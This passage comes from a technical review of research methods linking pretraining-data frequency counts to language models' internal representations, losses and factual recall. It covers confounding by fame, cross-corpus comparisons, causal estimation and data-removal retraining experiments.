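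The method used to analyze the geometry also affects the result. In *Number Representations in LLMs* (2025), larger numbers lay closer together under PCA, but not under partial least squares, which looks for directions that vary with the number's value. Cacioli argues that both kinds of result can be right, because a logarithmic curve is straight enough over short stretches for a linear method to work. He compared all 325 distances between 26 numbers, using a permutation test that accounts for there being only 26 numbers. *Same Geometry, Opposite Noise* (2026) also uses 26 numbers. It reports rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.85 between corpus frequency and how much a number's hidden state varies, at 16 layers in each of three models. All 48 correlations use the same list of 26 frequencies.

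Changing the training data gives firmer evidence than any of these correlations. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) compares models trained on 10 billion tokens of ordinary web text with models trained on altered versions. One version replaces every number with a random one, drawn according to how often each number occurs, which keeps the frequencies but destroys every association between numbers. Models trained on it still developed patterns with periods of 2, 5 and 10, as models trained on the original text do. Other aspects of the geometry depended on which words and numbers occurred together. So a plain frequency count is the right predictor of the periodic patterns, but predicting other aspects of the geometry may require a co-occurrence count.

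### Predicting a count from the network

Merullo and colleagues also ran their analysis in reverse, testing whether measurements of a model could predict how often it had processed a term. This would be useful for models whose weights are public but whose data is secret. They used a random forest, which in this case averaged the predictions of 100 decision trees. One version used only the language model's accuracy and the probability of the right answer. The other also used four LRE measurements, including faithfulness and causality. They trained each version on all relations but one and tested it on the one left out.

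A prediction counted as correct if it was within a factor of ten of the true count. With LRE measurements, about 70 percent of the predictions for objects in OLMo 7B were correct. The average error was a factor of 8 (2.1 in natural-log units) with these measurements and a factor of 67 (4.2) without them. The most useful input was a strict version of causality that counts an edit only if the intended answer becomes the model's top choice.

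They then trained on one model and tested on the other, correcting for the difference in training tokens:

| Share of predictions within a factor of ten | Objects in GPT-J | Objects in OLMo | Pairs in GPT-J | Pairs in OLMo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With LRE measurements | 65% | 49% | 76% | 68% |
| Probabilities and accuracy only | 42% | 41% | 66% | 60% |
| Always guess the average | 31% | 41% | 57% | 67% |

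Pairs have the highest scores, but guessing the average does nearly as well for them because their counts are bunched together. If log counts follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, guessing the average is right 68 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent for a standard deviation of 2. The gain over guessing the average therefore matters more than the raw score. It is largest for objects in GPT-J, at 34 points, and is one point for pairs in OLMo. The margins of error are 7 to 17 points.

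The choice of count affects these scores in a way that better inputs can't fix. If a method predicted true exposure perfectly, but the counts used to grade it had a typical error of 1.0 on the base-10 scale, about a third of its predictions would be marked wrong. With a typical error of 0.5, about 5 percent would be. Merullo and colleagues left out everything with a count of one or zero, so their result doesn't cover whether the model processed something at all, which might be what an outsider most wants to know.

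### Recomputing one result under several counts

The best way to measure a choice's effect is to hold everything else fixed. A researcher picks one result, such as the correlation between causality and log co-occurrence, and keeps the same model, facts and scores. She records which count is her main one before looking at any correlation. Then she changes one row of the table at a time, recalculates the correlation on the facts that have a value under both counts, and bootstraps the difference between the two correlations by resampling relations.

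| Choice | Main count | Alternative | Published comparison on a network's internals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Content | Subject and object together | Subject alone, object alone | Yes, by Merullo and colleagues and by Rohweder and colleagues, with different winners |
| Names | All aliases | One exact form | No, only on models' answers |
| Window | Training sequence | Sentence, whole document | Merullo and colleagues compared the counts, but not the resulting correlations |
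| Repeats | Every occurrence | Once per window | No |
| Version | The text the model trained on | The same text without near-duplicates | No |
| Time | Up to the checkpoint | Whole corpus | No |
| Average within a relation | Mean of the logs | Log of the mean | Yes, by Rohweder and colleagues (0.42 and 0.46) |
| Zeros | Search again, then add one | Drop them | No |
| Statistic | Spearman | Pearson on log counts | Each study reports one of the two |
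| Level | Relations | Facts within each relation | Not with corpus counts |

Changing one row at a time can miss choices that matter only in combination. For example, including aliases may make no difference when counting by document but a large difference when counting by sentence, because the second mention is often a short name. Ten rows with two options each give 1,024 combinations, and it isn't necessary to run them all. But someone who runs fifty should report every result, because the best of fifty correlations will look good even if none of the counts is better than the others.

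Most of the table takes little computation once the matches are saved to disk. The scan needs the most resources, and Rohweder and colleagues' document counts took about 1,200 processor-hours and 3.6 terabytes of storage. Adding new names requires another scan, and so does using a deduplicated version, unless the researcher removes near-duplicates among her own matches. The choice of names and the choice of whether to deduplicate can also move individual items the furthest, and their effect on a network's internals is still unmeasured.

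## Separating frequency from fame and other things that go with it

An accurate count can predict a property of a model even when frequency doesn't cause that property. Names that appear often in a corpus tend to belong to famous people and large countries. Tokenizers usually split these names into fewer pieces, and writers mention them in more varied ways. If one of these other properties produces the result, the count will still correlate with the result, a problem statisticians call confounding.

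Suppose that how well a fact fits a linear map depends on fame, with a correlation of 0.7, but not on frequency. If fame and log count have a correlation of 0.8, log count will still have a correlation of 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 with the fit. More careful counting would probably raise this misleading correlation, because it would remove noise.

### What goes with frequency

Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, measured how closely counts of entities in training data match their fame. They indexed 7.4 trillion tokens of Olmo 3's training data and counted how often 400 entities of each of five types appeared under all their unambiguous names. They then compared these counts with Wikipedia page views from July 2015 to the end of 2024.

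| Entities of each type | Average rank correlation of count and page views | Range across the five types |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 400 | 0.76 | 0.69 (products) to 0.83 (locations) |
| The 200 rarest | 0.10 | −0.02 (locations) to 0.27 (products) |
| The 200 most common | 0.41 | 0.16 (art) to 0.70 (locations) |

The correlation in the first row is higher than an ordinary sample would give, because Mozafari and colleagues started with 5,000 entities per type and kept only the two extremes. Each of the other rows covers a narrower range of counts, which lowers the correlation. Still, the table suggests that it's easier to separate frequency from fame among entities of similar frequency than across the whole range.

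They also asked two Olmo models which of two entities is more popular, and concluded that the answers follow exposure more closely than they follow page views. The reported correlations don't test this directly, because they compare exposure with the answers and with page views, but don't compare the answers with page views. A partial correlation between answers and exposure, controlling for page views, would be a better test.

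Frequency is also confounded with properties of the name. Rare tokens tend to be longer and more often capitalized than common ones, as *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) points out, so restricting a study to single-token words doesn't make the words alike in other ways. Properties of the thing named can be confounders too. Chan and colleagues had to separate how often a country is mentioned from its area because larger countries are mentioned more often.

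Models are pretrained on text, not page views, so fame can affect a model only through text. A famous person appears in more kinds of documents, in more wordings and near more related facts than an obscure person with the same number of mentions. This makes page views hard to use as a control. If a count misses half of someone's aliases, page views will correlate with the missing mentions, and a regression will attribute the effect of those mentions to fame.

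Frequency can itself be the confounder. *The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty* (2026) tests how well a word's surprisal and its rarity in Pythia's pretraining data each predict the novelty of a metaphor. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives a word. With Pythia-70M, the correlation between surprisal and novelty peaks at 0.62 after 268 million training tokens and falls to 0.46 by 15 billion. The correlation between rarity and novelty is 0.63 at both points. A researcher who tested only surprisal could mistake an effect of word frequency for a sign that the model represents metaphors.

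### The same sentence in two corpora

Nik Khah compared two models whose training corpora contain the same sentences in different numbers, so a sentence's frequency varies while its text stays fixed. He measured the loss of an OLMo 2 model and a standard Pythia model of similar size on 747 sentences from the middle of six novels. The rank correlation between the sentences' counts in the two corpora is only 0.15, so many sentences are common in one and fairly rare in the other. If exposure matters, the model that trained on more copies of a sentence should have the lower loss on it.

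A simple model shows what this comparison cancels. Let $L_m(s)$ be the loss of model $m$ on sentence $s$ from book $k$, and $c_m(s)$ the number of copies in that model's corpus:

$$L_m(s) = q(s) + t_m(k) - b \ln\big(c_m(s)+1\big)$$

Here $q(s)$ is how hard the sentence is for any model, $t_m(k)$ is how hard the book's prose is for this model in particular, and $b$ is the effect of exposure. Subtracting Pythia's loss from OLMo's gives

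$$L_O - L_P = \big[t_O(k) - t_P(k)\big] - b\left[\ln(c_O+1) - \ln(c_P+1)\right]$$

$q(s)$ cancels out, which removes the effects of the sentence's length, fluency and fame as long as both models respond to these in the same way. The difference between the models' results for a whole book remains. To remove it, Nik Khah subtracted each book's average from both the loss differences and the count differences, then calculated the rank correlation across all sentences.

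| Comparison | OLMo 2 7B and Pythia 6.9B | OLMo 2 13B and Pythia 12B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Within books, 747 sentences | −0.084 (p = 0.016) | −0.065 (p = 0.067) |
| Between books, six medians | −0.94 | −0.49 |

The within-book correlations have the expected sign but are tiny. Exposure accounts for less than 1 percent of the variance in the loss difference, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the 7B pair's correlation is roughly −0.16 to −0.01. The result for the larger pair adds little independent support, because it uses the same sentences and counts.

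Taken alone, the six book medians for the 7B pair show a nearly perfect relationship. The main worry is confounding, since a rank correlation that far from zero would arise by chance only about once in 60 times with six books. The OLMo 2 model may predict Melville's style better than the Pythia model does, perhaps because its corpus contains more prose of that kind, and *Moby Dick* also happens to have relatively many copies in OLMo-mix-1124.

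Nik Khah used model size to try to tell whether memorization or style explained the pattern between books. Memorization usually grows with model size, so if it were the explanation, the correlation should be stronger for the larger pair of models. On the 585 sentences he used for this test, the correlation was −0.89 for the 7B pair and −0.43 for the 13B pair. This favors style, but only weakly, since the confidence interval for the change runs from −0.63 to 0.74.

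The same problem appeared when he compared each model's loss with the counts in its own corpus. With all the books together, loss rose slightly with the number of copies in the three OLMo 2 models and fell slightly in the two Pythia models. Within books, the correlations were negative in all four models he could test this way (−0.016 to −0.056), but none was significant.

Sentences with more copies might show a clearer effect, but those with more than about 1,000 copies are famous lines that are common in both corpora. For the middle 80 percent of ordinary sentences, the count in OLMo-mix-1124 is between 0.4 and 12 times the count in the Pile. For the famous lines, the range is 6 to 37 times, and all twelve are more common in OLMo-mix-1124. The ratio therefore varies much less among the famous lines, where the loss starts to give a strong signal, so it is hard to separate the effect of the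 number of copies from the effect of fame.

The study is a preprint by one author, and it covers only English literary prose and models of up to 13 billion parameters. He ran the 12B and 13B models in 8-bit precision to save memory, which adds noise and may have weakened their correlations. The exact counts are lower bounds, and errors in them would also bias the result toward zero. Most importantly for interpretability, he measured loss, not internal representations. He also counted only word-for-word copies of sentences from novels, whereas a model can learn that Paris is the capital of France from thousands of different sentences. A weak effect of copies on loss is therefore no reason to dismiss the effect of co-occurrence on linear representations.

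### Comparisons that hold other things fixed

Each point in Merullo and colleagues' main comparison is a whole relation, so the comparison resembles the six book medians more than the 747 sentences. Relations differ in many ways besides frequency, such as how many plausible answers they have and how many tokens those answers take. A researcher can remove everything that the facts in a relation share by subtracting the relation's average log count and average score from each fact's log count and score, then correlating what is left. This doesn't remove differences between facts in the same relation, such as France being more famous than Palau.

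When groups contain different mixtures of rare and common items, each group should also get the same weight. *FreqBLiMP* (2026), which tests models' grammar with pairs of sentences, averages the scores for each type of grammar test within each frequency band, then weights the types equally. Otherwise, a difficult type with many rare words could make rare words look harder than they are. The frequencies come from a general word list, so the result doesn't depend on exact counts in each model's corpus, but it can't show the additional effect of a model's own exposure to the words.

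**Facts in two corpora.** Applying the same-sentence design to facts is harder because corpora agree much more about facts, with a rank correlation of 0.95 between the Pile and C4 in the counts of Kandpal and colleagues. Subtracting two such similar counts removes most of the real variation and keeps the errors. If both log counts have the same spread, a reliability of $R$ and a correlation of $r$ with each other, and their errors are independent, the reliability of their difference is

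$$\frac{R-r}{1-r}$$

With $R=0.97$ and $r=0.95$, the reliability of the difference is 0.4, so more than half its variance would be counting error. With $r=0.15$, as for the sentences from novels, the reliability would be 0.96. It helps to look for facts whose counts differ greatly between the corpora. Some will differ only because the matcher failed in one corpus, so a researcher should read a sample of matches from both.

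A researcher can also use matched controls, pairing facts from the same relation that have similar page views and equally long names but very different counts. Matching has a similar weakness. When an entity has a much higher count than others of similar fame, its name often has another meaning, as with a little-known band named after an everyday word, and the count includes uses of that other meaning. The more closely the pairs match on fame, the larger the share of the remaining difference in counts that comes from these errors.

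A control can also differ from the original in unintended ways. Nik Khah changed one word in each of 92 sentences to a near-synonym and checked that the new sentence never occurred in the corpus. The original had the lower loss in at least 92 percent of pairs, by a median of about 0.4 nats per token, which makes each of its tokens about 1.5 times as probable on average. The gap arises because the original word fits the sentence better than the replacement, but it can be mistaken for memorization. In the 1B and 7B models, it was no larger for originals with hundreds of copies than for those with fewer than ten. The choice of control also matters for famous lines. OLMo 2 1B's AUROC for these lines is 0.83 when the controls are edited versions and 0.94 when they are newly written modern sentences.

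One sign of an effect beyond word choice is that the median gap for the famous lines grew with model size, from 0.55 nats in the 1B model to 0.79 in the 7B and 0.93 in the 13B. The lines are equally famous in each case, so fame alone can't explain the growth. Larger models seem to have memorized them better, although the evidence comes from only twelve lines.

**Shuffled counts.** A researcher can estimate how large a correlation chance alone produces by shuffling the counts among the facts in each relation, recalculating the correlation, and repeating this several thousand times. Nik Khah used the equivalent method of shuffling the loss differences within each book 5,000 times. A correlation that exceeds nearly all the shuffled ones is unlikely to be due to chance, but it can still come from fame, because shuffling also breaks the link between counts and fame. Shuffling only among facts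 with similar page views and name lengths keeps most of that link, so a correlation that exceeds nearly all of those shuffled ones is better evidence that frequency has an effect.

The count from a corpus the model didn't train on is another useful baseline. Copies in the Pile can't affect a model trained only on OLMo-mix-1124. If the Pile count predicts that model's causality scores as well as the OLMo-mix-1124 count does, the prediction may depend on fame or some other property of the fact that is the same in both corpora.

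### Estimating an effect without retraining

In *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022) tried to estimate the effect of co-occurrence from existing models and counts. They studied 32 BERT-type models, which fill in a missing word in a sentence, and counted the sentences in Wikipedia and a collection of books that contain both the subject and a possible object. They asked whether a model picks the object that occurs most often with the subject, whatever the sentence is about.

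They first drew a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to those that it directly affects. The graph determines which variables a researcher has to hold fixed. If $X$ is the possible cause, $Y$ the outcome and $Z$ the variables to hold fixed, then

$$P(Y \mid do(X)) = \sum_z P(Y \mid X, Z=z)\, P(Z=z)$$

The notation $do(X)$ means setting $X$ to a value instead of observing it. Here, $X$ is whether an object is the subject's most common partner, $Y$ is whether the model predicts that object, and $Z$ is the co-occurrence count, grouped into five bands. The researchers compared the most common object with the second most common one for the same subject and sentence. For example, the web browser Safari occurs with Apple in 269 sentences and with Google in 256.

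A model that answers correctly would also often choose the most common object. Elazar and colleagues therefore added sentences about a different relation, such as "Safari was sold to" in place of "Safari is a product of". A model that always answers correctly would score close to zero on their measure.

| Model | Effect of being the most common object, in percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| BERT-base | 18.5 |
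| 25 BERT models with different random seeds, average | 17.8 |
| ALBERT, four sizes | 14.0 to 16.5 |
| RoBERTa-base, which they trained themselves | 5.8 |
| The same designs with random weights | −0.1 to 0.5 |

In the 25 BERT models, the effect varied by relation, from almost zero for occupations to about 58 points for capitals and manufacturers. An average over all relations would hide this variation.

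The method needs no new training, but it can adjust only for variables the researcher measured, so the results depend on the graph being right. Elazar and colleagues assume that they observed every relevant variable, and they call this assumption strong and untestable. Fame isn't in the graph, and although comparing objects for the same subject holds the subject's fame fixed, the object's fame can still vary. The count bands are also wide, and the top one has no upper limit. Paris occurs with France in 31,535 sentences and with Germany in 3,042, yet both pairs are in the top band. Some of the large effect for capitals could come from count differences within a band.

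### Changing the training data

An experiment can change the count directly by retraining a model. When Kandpal and colleagues removed the matching documents for a sample of quiz questions, the new model trained for 30 percent fewer steps, which made it slightly worse overall. They therefore compared it with the original model only on the questions whose documents they had removed. Accuracy fell most on the questions that had lost many documents, which a general decline wouldn't easily explain.

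Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, developed a cheaper method that retrains only a short stretch of pretraining:

1. Choose the test items that a model first answers correctly at a particular checkpoint and continues to answer correctly later.
2. Search the training data from just before that checkpoint for documents that match these items.
3. Replace the matching documents with others of the same length, where possible.
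4. Go back to the previous checkpoint, including the state of the optimizer, and train on the edited data in the original order.
5. Compare the result with a model retrained on the unedited data.

The fifth step is necessary because running the same training twice gives slightly different models. In one test, OLMo 2 7B answered all the selected science questions correctly in the original run but only 80.6 percent of them on average after retraining on identical data. Anyone who compared the edited run only with the original would wrongly attribute that drop to the edit.

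For facts such as capitals and citizenships, Nadkarni and colleagues took a stretch of the training data and removed every document that contained both the subject and the object. These made up 0.5 to 4.7 percent of the documents. Accuracy fell but stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above the score from always guessing the most common answer. Removing every document that contained either the subject or the object brought accuracy down to that baseline, but it meant replacing 17 to 44 percent of the documents. When they instead moved documents containing both from the next stretch into this one, the model answered more of the facts correctly at an earlier checkpoint.

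These results are good evidence that text about the entities helps a model learn the facts, but they don't measure how much a typical fact depends on its total count. One of the 7B experiments edited only steps 2,000 to 2,150. If matches were spread evenly, even a perfect edit removed only 7 percent of a fact's exposure up to step 2,150, a change of 0.03 on a base-10 log scale. A cut that small could hardly have such a large effect on an average fact. The effect was probably large here because the researchers chose facts that the model had only just learned, so a small cut was enough to change its answer.

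### Topic and context change with the count

Removing documents about France and Paris also removes text about French politics, hotels and football. If the model then does worse at naming France's capital, the loss of that other text could be the reason. Nadkarni and colleagues checked accuracy on all the other facts and found that it hardly changed, so the edits didn't damage the model in general. They also replaced the matching documents with ones that expressed the same relation for other entities, such as a different country and its capital. Accuracy fell about as much as with random replacements, which suggests that the specific pair mattered more than the general subject of capitals. Neither check separates the effect of the sentence that states the fact from the effect of the rest of the text about France.

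Editing single words changes the topic less. In another experiment, the researchers swapped "he" and "she" in documents that mention certain professions, which reduced the model's tendency to link those professions with one gender. The swap changed at most 0.7 percent of tokens, but because pronouns are common, it shifted the overall distribution of words about as much as removing documents with both names did. So an edit that preserves the topic can still change other counts.

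Experiments with invented content avoid the link between frequency and fame. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) describes one with 50 pairs of fictional people. The researchers continued training three existing models on 4,000 sentences and varied how much more often one person in a pair appeared than the other. More exposure increased the model's preference for a person in all nine runs, though the average effect was about ten times larger in Ministral than in Llama. Nobody had written about these people before, so their fame can't explain the result. But brief training on sentences about invented people may not affect a model in the same way as years of web text about real people, which it processes together with everything else in the corpus.

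### The matcher decides what gets removed

An intervention changes whatever the matcher finds, so it has the same recall and precision problems as a count. Nadkarni and colleagues searched for exact strings, and a document that uses only another name for the country stays in the data. When they turned to multiple-choice questions, many of which don't name an entity, they compared two ways of ranking documents. BM25 looks for shared words and gives rare words more weight, while DPR compares embeddings. Both removed 1,000 documents per question:

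| Questions | Model | Retrained on the same data | BM25 matches removed | DPR matches removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU | OLMo 2 1B | 89.8% | 76.0% | 86.0% |
| MMLU | OLMo 2 7B | 84.8% | 46.8% | 57.1% |
| SciQ | OLMo 2 1B | 89.8% | 48.3% | 59.4% |
| SciQ | OLMo 2 7B | 80.6% | 50.6% | 55.0% |

For MMLU and the 1B model, removing documents lowers accuracy by 13.8 points with one matcher and 3.8 with the other. The DPR result on its own might suggest that relevant documents hardly matter. But when GPT-5 judged samples of the matched documents, it found that between 10 and 61 percent contained enough information for the answer, depending on the questions and the matcher, and DPR did worse than BM25 on every set of questions. (GPT-5's judgments agreed only moderately with a human's.)

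Low recall is especially damaging if a model's performance depends on the logarithm of exposure. In this invented example, 1,000 documents state a fact and three matchers try to remove them:

| Matcher | Recall and precision | Unrelated documents removed | Documents left that state the fact | Change in log exposure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both exact names | 0.40 and 0.80 | 100 | 600 | −0.22 |
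| Both entities, all aliases | 0.80 and 0.50 | 800 | 200 | −0.70 |
| Either entity, all aliases | 0.99 and 0.05 | 18,810 | 10 | −2.00 |

The first matcher changes exposure so little that a strong effect could look weak. The third removes nearly all mentions of the fact, along with almost 19,000 other documents, so a large drop in performance could have many causes.

Before training a model on the edited data, a researcher can search the data with a different matcher to estimate how many statements of the fact remain, and read a sample of the removed documents to see what else was lost. She can also train a second model after removing the same number of documents about another entity of similar fame. If performance on the original fact falls by the same amount in both models, the fact's frequency didn't cause the drop.
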